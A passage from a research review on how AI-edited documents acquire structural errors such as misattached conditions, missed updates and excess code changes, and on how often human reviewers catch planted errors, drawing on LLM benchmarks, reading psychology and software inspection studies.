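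Attachment is hard for people too. Two annotators working separately on complex passages chose exactly the same words 81.2% of the time but agreed on where exceptions attached only 65.9% of the time. After discussion and a ruling on the remaining disputes, the figures rose to 92.4% and 86.8%. The researchers marked 8.6% of cases as ambiguous, mostly because the text left unclear which of two overlapping rules should take priority. So some of the answers counted as model errors are readings that a trained lawyer might defend. But ambiguity can't account for most of the errors, because when people built 100 trees from scratch, their links matched the published answers with a score of 0.97, about four times the best model's.

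### Specifications that a computer can check

A formal specification describes what a program must do in a notation that a computer can check. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had three models write formal specifications for 1,403 short C programs. People had written the programs to solve 500 programming-contest problems, and 903 of the programs were wrong. The researchers gave the models each program and its requirement in ordinary English, but didn't tell them when a program was faulty. The researchers then used a verification tool to try to prove that each program satisfied the specification written for it.

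In this design, a specification that matches the requirement should make a faulty program fail. A nonsensical specification also makes it fail, so the researchers ran up to 40 test cases per program to see which results each specification accepted. They called a specification "wrong" if it rejected the program without matching the requirement, "misled" if it described what the faulty program did, and "weak" if it was too permissive to expose the fault.

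| Specifications for the 903 faulty programs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.4-mini | DeepSeek-v4-pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 235 | 222 | 219 |
| Wrong | 156 | 103 | 109 |
| Misled | 27 | 48 | 36 |
| Weak | 6 | 35 | 33 |
| Impossible to classify | 303 | 82 | 116 |
| Invalid notation | 176 | 413 | 390 |

Each model wrote a correct specification for about a quarter of the faulty programs. Many of the other specifications failed for reasons unrelated to meaning, such as syntax errors. For each of the three models, about 55% of the valid specifications that the researchers could classify were correct. The remaining 45% is a better estimate of how often a valid specification differed from its requirement. It is still only an estimate, since the automatic classification agreed only moderately with human analysis of 150 specifications. The researchers also switched off the models' extended reasoning,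 which may have lowered the results.

None of these classes isolates structural errors. A specification can be wrong because a limit applies to the wrong quantity or because a number is off. It can be weak because a condition is missing or covers too few cases. Mohammad and Sheikh's benchmark labels structural faults, but its faults were planted, so it can't measure how often models make them.

The misled specifications matter especially to anyone who relies on the tool's approval, because each one led it to accept a program that did the wrong thing. The model had described the program instead of the requirement. Revising the specification in response to the tool's verdict didn't reliably prevent this. Wang, Chen and colleagues had models work out the requirement first, then write a specification and revise it up to three times. Across the three models, the share of faulty programs with a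 correct specification rose from 25% to 29%, but the revisions reduced the number GPT-5.5 got right from 256 to 251. The researchers suggest that when the program is wrong, a model can't tell whether its specification still needs work, and further revision may bring it closer to the program's behaviour.

### Statements that should have changed

An edit can also make a sentence wrong without touching it, as when a cross-reference keeps its number while the rules around it are rearranged. *EditPropBench* (Kruthof, 2026) tests a related problem, in which a model changes one fact that other statements depend on. In one example, the instruction is to change the size of a collection from 215 documents to 80. Elsewhere, the manuscript calls the collection "neither tiny nor sprawling" and mentions "a few hundred items". Both descriptions now need to change, although neither contains the number 215.

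The benchmark has 122 editing tasks on artificial research papers. Kruthof generated the papers from a map linking each fact to the sentences that depend on it, so the 1,907 sentences that should change are known in advance. About three-quarters of them repeat the figure or use a standard label for it, such as "medium-scale", and the rest describe it more loosely.

When asked to edit the whole paper directly, Claude Opus correctly updated 1,464 of the 1,465 sentences that contained the figure or the standard label. It correctly updated only 70.5% of the sentences with looser wording, and the lowest score among the other four models was 14.8%. An average over all the sentences would have hidden the gap between the two kinds of sentence. In a variant of the benchmark that mixes easy and hard sentences, simple search-and-replace updated 75% of them.

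Asking Claude Opus to write a short plan before editing lowered its score on the looser wording from 70.5% to 55.5%. With a plan, it failed on 106 sentences that it had got right without one, and fixed only 34 that it had previously missed. Kruthof suggests that the plan may have left out some of the sentences or made the model too cautious about changing anything else, but the data don't distinguish between these explanations. A reviewer who approves a plan and then checks only the places it lists would also miss any sentences the plan left out.

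These are missed updates, not misplaced text, so the scores don't show how often models attach a condition to the wrong rule. They are relevant because, as in a structural error, the fault lies in how one sentence relates to another. A diff lists only what has changed, so it won't show the fault. Such dependencies seem to be common in real documents. Kruthof used a language model as a classifier and found that 74 of 199 recent papers about benchmarks and datasets contained qualitative claims that rest on a number. Model performance on real papers remains untested, and the human check on the scoring covered only 64 items.

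### Changes that nobody asked for

Models also change text they should have left alone. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) measured this in code, where they could know the smallest correct change. They took 400 short, working Python functions, planted one or two small faults in each, and asked models to fix them. In half the tasks, the smallest correct repair changed only one token, for example by replacing "<" with "<=". In one case, a single-line repair passed all the tests, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60.

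To measure excess, the researchers count the tokens that a model inserted, deleted or replaced, divide by the length of the longer version, and subtract the same figure for the smallest repair. Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the average excess was 0.195, which means that a model that fixed the fault typically also changed about a fifth of the function unnecessarily. Asking models to "keep as much of the original code as possible" lowered the average to 0.131 and raised the share of working repairs by 2.3 percentage points. Larger models and more reasoning didn't consistently help.

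Zhu and colleagues then had GPT-5.5 classify the 530 most excessive repairs that still passed their tests. Of these, 64% added checks or fallbacks, and 63% reworked how data moved through the function instead of fixing the fault where it was. Another category, covering 35% of the repairs, changed what the function returned or its effects on other data without failing a test. This category could include structural errors, such as the same operations in a different order or under a different condition. But it also covers simple additions, and when five models applied the labels independently, they agreed less about this category than about any other. The study therefore gives no rate for structural errors. It is relevant mainly because each unnecessary change adds a place where one could occur and more code for a reviewer to read.

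Of the five studies, only this one asked people how hard the results were to review. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of repairs, without knowing which model had written them, and chose the one in each pair that was easier to review. In about 95% of the pairs with a clear winner, they preferred the repair with less excess. But both repairs in each pair passed the tests, and the developers weren't looking for faults, so their choices don't show which errors they would have caught.

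## Experiments on reading: how people overlook order and scope

Anyone who approves a transformed document has to notice when a word or a condition has moved. Psychologists have studied this ability mainly in single sentences, and they find that people sometimes misread a sentence as a more sensible one. In most experiments that swapped two neighbouring words, readers missed between 10% and 16% of the swaps. Errors of scope can be harder to see, and readers fail to see a few of them even when someone points them out.

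### Swapped words

"The white was cat big" isn't a sentence, but people who read it quickly sometimes accept it as one. Mirault, Snell and Grainger (2018) showed this in *You That Read Wrong Again! A Transposed-Word Effect in Grammaticality Judgments*, which tested 57 French speakers in a laboratory and 94 online. They swapped the third and fourth words of five-word sentences and asked participants to decide as quickly and accurately as possible whether each string of words was grammatical.

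People sometimes press the wrong button whatever they read, so the researchers needed a comparison. In their English illustration, they paired "The white cat was big" with "The black dog ran slowly" and exchanged the last words, which gave "The white cat was slowly" and "The black dog ran big". Then they swapped the third and fourth words in all four. A single swap can turn "The white was cat big" back into a correct sentence, but no single swap can do that for "The white was cat slowly". Both sets of strings contain the same words overall, so any difference in errors must come from whether a correct sentence is one swap away.

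Participants accepted about 16% of the swapped sentences in the laboratory and 12% online, but only about 3% of the comparison strings. Huang and Staub (2021) report these figures in *Using eye tracking to investigate failure to notice word transpositions in reading*. They suspected that the original set-up had inflated the errors, because each sentence appeared with the reader's gaze already near its middle. They had 50 American students start at the left, as in normal reading, and the students still missed 13.3% of the swaps.

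In a second experiment, 63 students read for comprehension. After two-thirds of the sentences, they answered a question about the content. After the rest, they were asked, "Was there anything wrong with that sentence?" They didn't know which question they would get until the sentence had disappeared. On average, they missed 14.4% of the swaps and reported errors in 7.7% of the correct sentences. Many students missed very few swaps, but a few missed a large share. Slower readers tended to do better, but reading speed explained only about 12% of the variation.

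Students who looked directly at both words still missed 11% of the swaps, compared with 16% or 17% when they skipped at least one of the words. When students noticed a swap, their eyes slowed down as soon as they reached the second word, but when they missed it, their eyes moved almost exactly as they did over a correct sentence. There were too few missed swaps to rule out a slight hesitation, but there was no obvious hesitation that could have prompted a reader to look again.

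People are more likely to miss a swap of two words within a phrase than one across a phrase boundary. "The girls gone have home" swaps two words within the phrase "have gone home", while "The have girls gone home" swaps words across the boundary between "the girls" and that phrase. Forty French speakers accepted 19.3% of the strings with a swap within a phrase and 8.2% of those with a swap across a boundary.

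### The dispute over the cause

Mirault and colleagues think people recognise several words at once, keep only rough track of where each one was, and then use their knowledge of grammar to assign the words to the most likely positions. Other researchers believe people recognise words one at a time. If overlooking swapped words depends on recognising words in parallel, the effect should disappear when only one word is visible at a time.

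In *The transposed-word effect does not require parallel word processing* (2022), Huang and Staub showed participants sentences such as "They hardly her text or call her" one word at a time, for a quarter of a second each. Participants missed the swapped words less often than when they saw whole sentences, but they still missed some. They may have noticed the error and then corrected the sentence in memory before they could answer, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which people could reject a sentence at any moment. Participants still missed about 10% of the swaps.

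In Huang and Staub's own explanation, readers recognize words strictly in order but sometimes don't fit a word into the sentence until they have recognized the next one. Their knowledge of grammar can then lead them to put the second word first.

In *The transposed-word effect provides no unequivocal evidence for parallel processing*, Milledge, Bhatia and colleagues (2023) compared three displays, with about 60 people for each. Participants accepted 12.5% of the swapped sentences when they saw them whole, 14.2% when the words appeared one by one in the middle of the screen, and 11.8% when each word appeared alone in its normal place. They accepted about 5% of the comparison strings with each display. Unlike Huang and Staub, the researchers found no drop in errors when words appeared one at a time, but they used a different group of people for each display, which makes a small difference harder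 to detect.

Supporters of parallel recognition have also found the transposed-word effect when they show words one at a time. *Transposed-word effects when reading serially* (2022), whose authors include Mirault and Grainger, reports it in people's errors but not in their response times. According to Milledge and colleagues, this group argues that showing words this way makes their positions clearer, which weakens the effect, and that the remaining errors occur because people settle for a plausible interpretation.

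Both sides accept that the effect can occur without parallel recognition, and that expectations about grammar and meaning can override the order on the page. They disagree about whether parallel recognition adds to the effect in ordinary reading. On either account, readers who miss a swap never have the wrong order in mind to object to, because they have already corrected it.

### The head-injury sentence

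The best-known error of scope in this research is "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored". Most people take it as advice to treat every head injury, however slight. Its literal meaning is the reverse:

1. "Too trivial to be ignored" means so trivial that nobody should ignore it, just as "too young to drive" means so young that the person shouldn't drive.
2. "No" denies that any head injury fits this description. There is no head injury so trivial that people shouldn't ignore it.
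3. Being trivial therefore never protects a head injury from being ignored, and people may ignore them all.

"No missile is too small to be banned" has the same structure as the head-injury sentence, but a sensible meaning. It means that governments can ban every missile, however small. In the same way, the head-injury sentence means that people can ignore every head injury, however trivial. Psychologists have known about the illusion since 1979 and call such sentences "depth charges", possibly because the problem becomes apparent only some time after the reader has taken in the sentence.

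In *A noisy-channel approach to depth-charge illusions*, Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2023) asked 58 people to rate 32 sentences of this type, and three variants of each, from 1 (makes no sense or is badly written) to 7 (makes perfect sense and is well written).

| Sentence | Literal meaning | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Some head injuries are too severe to be ignored. | Some are so severe that they need attention. | 5.70 |
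| **No head injury is too trivial to be ignored.** | **People may ignore any head injury, however trivial.** | **4.54** |
| No head injury is too severe to be ignored. | People may ignore any head injury, however severe. | 4.09 |
| Some head injuries are too trivial to be ignored. | Some need attention because they are so trivial. | 3.17 |

The depth charges scored higher than the other two kinds of nonsense, which suggests that many participants had a sensible meaning in mind. But they scored well below the sensible sentence. In an earlier summary of this work, *A noisy-channel explanation for depth-charge illusions*, Zhang, Ryskin and Gibson (2021) described such sentences as "overwhelmingly interpreted as plausible". An average just above the middle of the scale doesn't support so strong a claim. It also can't be converted into a percentage of misreadings, because one participant may have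 marked down a sentence for its meaning and another for its style.

Zhang and colleagues describe experiments from 2013 in which Gibson, Bergen and Piantadosi gave people simpler but implausible sentences and asked what had happened in them. "The cook baked a cake Lucy" literally means that the cook baked Lucy for the benefit of a cake. People gave the sensible answer instead of the literal one about 70% of the time for sentences of this kind, but only about 5% of the time for sentences such as "The girl was kicked by the ball". The first sentence makes sense if "for" is restored, whereas the second needs both "was" and "by" removed. People can therefore read even absurd sentences literally if the sensible alternative requires enough changes.

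### Good-enough reading

On one account, which psychologists call good-enough processing, people work out only as much of a sentence's meaning as they seem to need and leave the rest of its structure vague. In a classic example, many people answer the question "How many of each type of animal did Moses take on the ark?" without noticing that the ark was Noah's. Another example is "When an airplane crashes, where should the survivors be buried?" According to Zhang and colleagues, people catch such errors more easily when the sentence emphasizes the incorrect word or when the error falls within their own expertise, as one would expect if people closely examine only the parts that seem to matter.

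The account can also explain the head-injury sentence. After "no", people may treat "too" as if it were "enough". Most people think they have read "No head injury is trivial enough to be ignored", which is good advice. In O'Connor's experiments, readers were twice as likely to fall for the illusion in sentences with "too" as in matching sentences with "enough".

A simpler explanation is that the sentence has too many negatives to keep track of ("no", "too", "trivial" and "ignored"). If so, people with better working memory should understand it more often. In a German experiment that Zhang and colleagues review, those people slowed down at "trivial" and "ignored" but were no less likely to get the meaning wrong. Other studies found that the wrong meaning can persist even after people have learned how such sentences work. Extra effort alone doesn't seem to prevent the error reliably.

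### The noisy-channel account

The other main account treats misreading as a reasonable guess. Writers make slips and readers misperceive words, so the sentence that reaches a reader's mind may not be the one the writer intended. The reader weighs what was printed against what was probably meant, as in this formula:

P(intended | printed) ∝ P(intended) × P(printed | intended)

The left side is the probability that the writer intended a particular sentence, given the one on the page. P(intended) is how likely the writer was to intend that sentence before the page is taken into account, and P(printed | intended) is the chance that the intended sentence would end up as the printed one. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the reader multiplies the two numbers for each candidate sentence and compares the results.

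Suppose 1,000 people write about whether to ignore head injuries. Of these, 995 mean that nobody should, and five mean that everybody may. All five write "No head injury is too trivial to be ignored", which literally expresses their view. About 20 of the other 995 (2%) write the same sentence by mistake. So about 80% of the people who write it (20 out of 25) mean the opposite of its literal meaning, and a reader who misreads it is more likely to understand what the writer meant.

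Zhang and colleagues tested both parts of the formula. For P(intended), they asked 31 people how much they agreed with the sensible version of each sentence. Agreement ranged from 6.61 out of 7 for treating all head injuries to 3.09 for abandoning artificial ingredients, "no matter how harmless they are". The more people agreed with the sensible version, the higher the depth charge sentence had been rated in the first experiment. The other three kinds of sentence showed no clear relationship between agreement and rating.

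For P(printed | intended), they proposed that writers who mean "No head injury is so trivial as to be ignored" could easily write "too trivial to be ignored" by mistake, since "too … to" is far more common in English. When 43 people rated how easily a fast speaker might make various slips, this one averaged 5.24 out of 7 and the reverse slip 4.52. The theory predicts that readers will correct a nonsensical sentence with "too … to" more often than one with "so … as to", and a final experiment with 47 people confirmed this.

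The researchers first assumed that the slip was a missing or extra "not", but switched to a different slip when this didn't fit how people read the sentences. That weakens the evidence, because a theory is harder to refute if its assumed slip can be replaced, though the second choice did lead to a new prediction that came true. The estimates of how likely each slip is also rest on people's intuitions, not on counts of real slips. Some linguists doubt that there is an illusion at all. They think "too … to" has a second meaning after "no", which makes the usual interpretation correct.

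The two accounts overlap, and supporters of each cite some of the same findings, but the accounts imply different remedies. If readers leave the structure vague, a task that forces them to spell it out should help. If they rely on a guess about what the writer meant, making them less sure of that guess before they read should also help.

### A phrase after a list

The literal meaning of a depth charge or a sentence with swapped words is wrong or missing, but a phrase after a list often has two sensible meanings, and readers have to choose between them. In Randall and Solan's experiment, which used a list of athletes and photographers, most people applied the phrase to both groups, even when it was "with their cameras", which suited the photographers better.

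The researchers then reversed the nouns for another 53 people. In "Photographers and athletes with their cameras", the more likely camera owners come first, but English grammar doesn't let "with their cameras" skip the nearer noun and modify only the farther one. If people had gone by meaning alone, many would have answered "the photographers". Only 3.1% did, and 90.3% applied the phrase to both groups. Grammar limited the influence of plausibility, which fits the literal reading that most people gave to "The girl was kicked by the ball".

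In a third experiment, 57 people read sentences that more closely resembled rules, such as "In parking area A, people may park cars, mopeds, and trucks with permit stickers." They applied phrases like "with permit stickers" to the whole list in 76.3% of answers and to the last item alone in 18.7%. When the phrase was "on weekends", they applied it to the whole list in 91.5% of answers and responded about a second faster. The researchers argue that "on weekends" says when people may park, so it modifies the verb and readers don't have to decide which nouns it applies to. They therefore criticise an earlier study by Tobia, Slocum and Nourse, which had treated answers about "on weekends" as evidence of how people read phrases that modify nouns.

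The permit-sticker example shows a problem with relying on a second reviewer. At those rates, two randomly chosen people could disagree in up to 29% of cases, with one taking the rule to cover every vehicle and the other only trucks. Both might approve the sentence without discovering that they had read it differently.

Randall and Solan's participants were also unusually careful, because the analysis included only people who answered all 12 filler questions correctly. Some of these questions followed sentences that invite a misreading, such as "While Mary was dusting the clock started to chime", which can briefly suggest that Mary was dusting the clock. Each experiment excluded between 44% and 57% of its recruits for wrong or incomplete answers or for rushing, so the results describe more attentive readers. They also concern lists of nouns, whereas the approval requirement in the agent's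 permissions applies to two verbs, "restart" and "change".

### From single sentences to documents

Reviewing a transformed document differs from the tasks in these experiments. The participants read short sentences without context, and many were under time pressure, while a reviewer has more time and can compare the result with the source. But the experiments were easier in other ways. Half of the strings that Mirault and colleagues showed were ungrammatical, so participants knew that errors were common. The swaps also broke the grammar, whereas a condition attached to the wrong action usually leaves a grammatical sentence with a sensible meaning. Some of these differences make errors easier to catch in document review and others make them harder, so a miss rate of 10% to 16% can't serve as an estimate for it. Experiments that plant errors in whole documents measure reviewers' miss rate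 more directly.

Pegado and Grainger (2020) showed people two strings of words and asked whether they were the same. People found a difference harder to detect when two words had swapped places than when one had been replaced with a different word. Having both versions therefore doesn't remove the difficulty with order.

The noisy-channel formula also suggests that a reviewer can fail in two ways. Suppose a reviewer checks the list that lets the agent restart a service without approval, hasn't read the source, and considers the strict and the loose rule equally likely. Suppose also that a writer who meant the strict rule would produce this list by mistake 2% of the time, while a writer who meant the loose rule would always produce it. The probability that the strict rule was intended is then 0.5 × 0.02 divided by (0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 1), or about 2%. If the source states the strict rule, this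 reviewer approves the wrong rule despite reading the list correctly.

A second reviewer has just read the source and trusts the model, so they are 99% sure in advance that the list will state the strict rule. The probability is then 0.99 × 0.02 divided by (0.99 × 0.02 + 0.01 × 1), or about 66%, so they will probably read the strict rule into a list that doesn't contain it. The numbers are invented, and nobody has tested the formula on such reviewers. If it applies to them, the first reviewer needs to consult the source, and the second needs to work out what the list permits before looking at the source again.

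## Experiments on review: how many planted errors people catch

When researchers have planted errors in requirements, program code or draft messages, reviewers have typically found between a quarter and a half of them. They missed the rest even though they could reread the document, take notes and try out cases, which the people in the sentence experiments had little chance to do. Few of the review experiments planted structural errors, so most of the figures measure how well people review documents in general.

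### Deciding what rules permit

A reviewer can catch a moved condition by working out what the document permits, but people find this hard to do in their heads. In *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this skill in 62 adults with a game of capture the flag. The blue team has to reach a flag on a grid and carry it home while avoiding any stationary red players. Each question showed a starting position and a set of rules for blue's movements. The rules were valid only if every plan that obeyed them won the game. Participants had to say whether the rules were valid, allowed blue to lose, or were impossible to follow.

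The rules were in signal temporal logic, a formal notation for what must be true at which times. A rule might require blue to stay off a square for the first ten steps, or to reach the flag before the twentieth. Participants saw the rules in three formats: raw formulas, decision trees, and text that replaced the symbols with English words, put each condition on its own line and indented the nested ones. After practice questions with feedback, everyone answered 30 questions and earned 67 cents for each correct answer.

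The average score was 45%, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Guessing at random among three answers would have scored 33%. But half of the rule sets were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, which is above the average.

Participants called the rules valid more often than not, even when the rules let blue lose. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may look for one winning plan and stop when they find it. Suppose the rules tell blue to avoid the red players and reach the flag, but not to carry it home. A plan in which blue carries the flag home anyway obeys these rules and wins, so a person who imagines only that plan will call the rules valid. They will see the problem only if they also imagine blue stopping at the flag, which the rules allow. A reviewer of the server agent's permissions makes the same mistake by trying only cases with approval.

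Participants' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. They were less than a tenth of a standard deviation more confident when they were right than when they were wrong. The 13 people who knew formal methods (mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems) were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. People more familiar with formal methods tended to score higher, but the correlation was only 0.28.

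The format made no significant difference to accuracy, although participants preferred the English version. Unfamiliar symbols therefore can't explain most of the errors. The length and nesting of the rules had no significant effect either, but all the rule sets were fairly short.

### Readers with training

Siu and colleagues also review earlier experiments in which trained readers did better. In Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's test, students taking a specification course correctly read the symbols of a notation called Z 89% of the time. They scored lower on questions that required more than recognising symbols, with 79% on logical implications and 63% on incomplete operations.

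Greenman and colleagues asked students and researchers who already knew a related logic whether a particular sequence of events satisfied a formula. This is easier than judging every sequence that a formula allows, and there were two possible answers instead of three. When Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data, right answers clearly outnumbered wrong ones in every group of questions except one, in which the sequence did not satisfy the formula.

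Vinter and colleagues found that even computer scientists with training in Z sometimes relied on habits from everyday language, such as treating a case as relevant to a rule because the same words appeared in both. A reviewer with that habit would tend to accept a list that repeats all the source's phrases, even if it applies them to the wrong things. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did.

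Short lessons may not help much. In a follow-up, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried active learning, a standard teaching method in which learners work through the material themselves, with and without feedback. Average accuracy was 65%, and neither version produced significantly better results than no active learning.

### Which kinds of error reviewers find

Software engineers have studied this kind of review for decades under the name "inspection". *A literature survey of the quality economics of defect-detection techniques* (2016) found that inspections caught an average of 34% of defects, with a median of 30%. The results ranged from 8.5% to 92.7%, so the average is a poor guide to any particular review. The survey found only one study that broke the results down by type of defect, and it showed large differences between types.

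A later experiment on security requirements does give such a breakdown. *An Efficient Approach for Reviewing Security-Related Aspects in Agile Requirements Specifications* (2020) compares a new reviewing technique with one in which reviewers read from a malicious hacker's viewpoint.

| Type of defect | Found from the hacker's viewpoint | Found with the new technique |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 32.2% | 92.4% |
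| Ambiguity | 29.5% | 45.2% |
| Inconsistency | 54.8% | 60.5% |
| Incorrect fact | 31.0% | 42.6% |

The new technique helped most with omissions. It added less than six points for inconsistencies, which are the closest of the four types to structural errors because they depend on how two statements relate. Reviewers who took the hacker's viewpoint found inconsistencies more often than any other type, so errors in the relations between parts aren't always the hardest to see. But a reviewer can notice an inconsistency because two statements clash, and a moved condition often creates no clash.

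Checklists have a mixed record. *An Empirical Comparative Study of Checklist based and Ad Hoc Code Reading* (2009) found no significant difference between reviewers who used a checklist and those who read the code however they liked. It cites two earlier experiments on software requirements that had the same result.

Broccia, Vegas and Ferrari (2026), in *The Role of Cognitive Abilities in Requirements Inspection*, gave 38 master's students a 15-item checklist and the requirements for two video games. The students' average F1 score for finding problems was 0.46 out of 1. The documents had many faults, with 96 in ten requirements in one of them, so the students had far more to find than someone looking for a single misplaced exception.

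All 15 items are about the requirements themselves, for example whether they are clear, testable and consistent with one another. None involves comparing them with an earlier document. A specification in which a condition has moved could therefore pass every item, just as the server agent's faulty list satisfied the drafting rule about modifiers.

For half of the task, the students also had a sequence diagram, which shows the order in which the parts of a system exchange messages. The average score was about the same with the diagram (0.46) as without it (0.47), even though the diagram might have helped students spot errors of order. Broccia and colleagues report that diagrams reduced detection among students who both had a good working memory and were good at rotating shapes mentally. The evidence for this is weak, because the result was significant only at a looser threshold than usual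 and nearly all the students did very well on the rotation test.

### Where the error is

Reviewers can also miss an error because of its position. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) asked 106 people, most of them software developers, to review a change to five short files of code. The researchers planted one defect in the first file and another in the last, without telling the participants. About half of the participants saw the two faulty files in swapped positions.

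One defect was in a discount rule. According to a comment above the code, customers at membership levels 2 to 4 get 10% off, but the code gave the discount only to those above level 2. The other was in a table of shipping rates, where a missing "break" instruction made the program apply the default rate to British orders on top of the British one. Both defects change a rule's scope, since the discount leaves out level 2 and the default rate wrongly includes Britain. But each comes from a wrong or missing piece of code, so a reviewer could find it by carefully comparing fragments.

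| Defect | Found when its file came first | Found when its file came last |
|---|---|---|
| Discount leaves out level 2 | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Default rate added to British orders | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The difference between positions was statistically significant only for the discount error. Fregnan and colleagues report that the odds of finding it fell by 64%, from 34:22 to 18:32. Across both positions, about half the participants found each defect, and 30 of the 106 found neither. Almost three-quarters of participants believed that position had not affected whether they found the discount error.

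Participants had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1, so their attention may have faded. However, people who spent longer on the whole review were no more likely to find either defect.

Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, looked for the same pattern in 330,343 real sets of code changes. Developers later had to fix bugs in 56.7% of the files that came first and 61.5% of those that came thirtieth. This small difference may not be due to position, because the usual alphabetical order can put different kinds of files at the top and bottom. With each extra file in a change, the odds that any given file received a comment fell by about 8.7%. Yet files with more comments were no less likely to need a fix later, perhaps because difficult code gets more comments and has more bugs. A manager therefore can't use the number of comments on a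 document to judge how safe it is.

Reviewers can recognise some errors only by combining information from several parts of a document. Software engineers call such errors in code "delocalized" defects. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Baum and colleagues in which people with better working memory found more delocalized defects, while working memory was only weakly associated with finding other kinds. Noticing that an exception has moved to a different rule is a similar task, because the reviewer has to remember where it was in the source while reading the new version. The experiment was on code, and nobody has shown that the result applies to prose.

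### Editing drafts written by AI

Reviewers of AI drafts don't seem to do any better. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted messages to patients that contained planted errors. The physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the factual errors, and about the same share of the omissions. The account is second-hand and leaves out how many physicians took part, how long they had and how often they objected to correct messages.

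*For the record*, a review of research on software that drafts clinical notes from speech, reports somewhat different findings. It says omissions may be especially hard to identify because the reviewer has to notice something that isn't there. It also reports that human review of notes made by speech recognition cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in their sentence, so its mistakes may be easier to spot than those in fluent AI drafts.

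The most detailed evidence on how people edit AI drafts comes from another field, audio description, which is narration that tells blind and partially sighted people what a video shows. In *How Do Novice Describers Edit AI Drafts?* (Do, Mirani and colleagues, 2026), 30 beginners described five short videos, one from scratch and four by editing AI drafts. Two drafts came from the bare prompt "describe the scene". The other two were better because the model had received professional guidelines and information about the video. The errors in these drafts were the model's own, not planted.

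Editors rarely corrected some errors in the better drafts, even with the video in front of them. In an origami lesson, the draft said to turn the paper 45 degrees, but the video showed a turn of 90. One of 13 editors corrected it. In a neuroscience lesson, the draft said that a circle was drawn around the centre of the neuron, but it surrounded the centre of one section. Only two of 15 editors changed that sentence. The neuroscience error is close to an attachment error, because "centre" is the right word but is attached to the wrong thing.

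The drafts also influenced what editors wrote themselves. For a clip from the film *Tangled*, one editor noticed that the draft had left out a character hiding behind some clothes, and added it. But the editor still called the character "the woman", as the draft did, instead of Rapunzel. Edits could also introduce errors. One editor changed "chili sauce" to "ketchup", although the video showed only an unidentified red sauce.

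One cooking video allows a rough comparison between editing an AI draft and writing from scratch. The video displayed an instruction to add half a teaspoon of baking powder, which both AI drafts omitted. Of the 16 people who wrote descriptions from scratch, 14 included it. Five of the eight people who edited the better draft added it, as did one of the six who edited the rougher draft. The researchers suggest that people with a lot to correct can overlook even an obvious omission. However, the groups were small, and this was one example from a much larger set of edits.

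### Time spent on review

The beginners took about 14 minutes to edit one of the better drafts, 31 minutes to edit a rougher one, and 38 minutes to write a description from scratch, though they wrote from scratch only for the easier videos. By the researchers' measure, the finished descriptions based on better drafts were 93% the AI's work. Most of the time saved with better drafts presumably came from having less to fix. The errors that survived suggest that some of it may have come from checking less, but the study can't separate the two.

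In medicine, the time savings are less clear. *For the record* reports that clinicians in a simulation took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft note. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients. In real clinics, doctors nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them. Many felt the drafts made their work easier, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

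Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and their doctors. The researchers concluded that editing an AI reply may take longer than writing one. The analysis wasn't a controlled experiment. None of these figures for editing time measures how many errors remained. A reviewer who spends five minutes improving the tone of a message may still approve a wrong condition.

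### Why reviewers miss errors

There are four common explanations for why reviewers miss errors: the text may read too smoothly to raise suspicion, or the reviewer may lack the source, have too little time, or presume that the text is right. The experiments only partly test these explanations.

A missing source can't alone explain why reviewers miss errors. In the code-review experiment, the correct discount rule was in plain English directly above the faulty code, and half of the participants still missed the mismatch. The people who edited audio descriptions also had their source, since they could replay the video. Having the source may still help a great deal, but none of these experiments gave it to some reviewers and withheld it from others, so they can't show how much it helps.

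Most of the evidence on whether spending more time helps reviewers is indirect. In the code-review experiment, reviewers who took longer were no better at finding errors, but they chose how long to spend. Some may have taken longer because they were careful and others because they were confused, which would have opposite effects on the results. Assigning time limits at random would avoid this problem.

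The capture-the-flag experiment comes closest to testing whether fluent wording hides errors, because it presented the same rules as formulas and as English. People did no worse with the English version, but it was a line-by-line translation of the symbols, not the polished prose that language models write. Do and colleagues compared rougher and better drafts, but the better ones were also more accurate and had fewer redundant passages, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of fluency.

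Participants' tendency to call rules valid is consistent with a presumption that a text is right, but it is equally consistent with stopping at the first winning plan. Siu and colleagues point out that their participants had no experience of how often such rules are valid, whereas someone who has approved a hundred good AI edits has reason to expect another. A study cited by Do and colleagues found that experts edited a draft differently depending on whether they believed AI had written it, so beliefs about the author can affect editing, though this doesn't show whether they affect how many errors people catch.

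There is some evidence that reviewers can change what they look for. Fregnan and colleagues describe an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which reviewers could see an earlier comment that pointed out a bug. The comment reminded them to check for kinds of bug that they usually ignored, and it didn't make them overlook the others. Seeing an example of a moved condition before starting might help reviewers in the same way.

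### Comparing structural errors with wrong words

None of these experiments planted structural errors and wrong words in the same documents, so they can't show which kind people miss more often. An experiment that did so would need to match the errors by their consequences. Otherwise, reviewers might find one kind more often just because it did more damage. The server agent's permissions show how to match them:

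- **Faithful version:** The agent may restart a service with an engineer's approval, and change its configuration with an engineer's approval.
- **Structural error:** The agent may restart a service, and change its configuration with an engineer's approval.
- **Wrong wording:** The agent may restart a service with or without an engineer's approval, and change its configuration with an engineer's approval.

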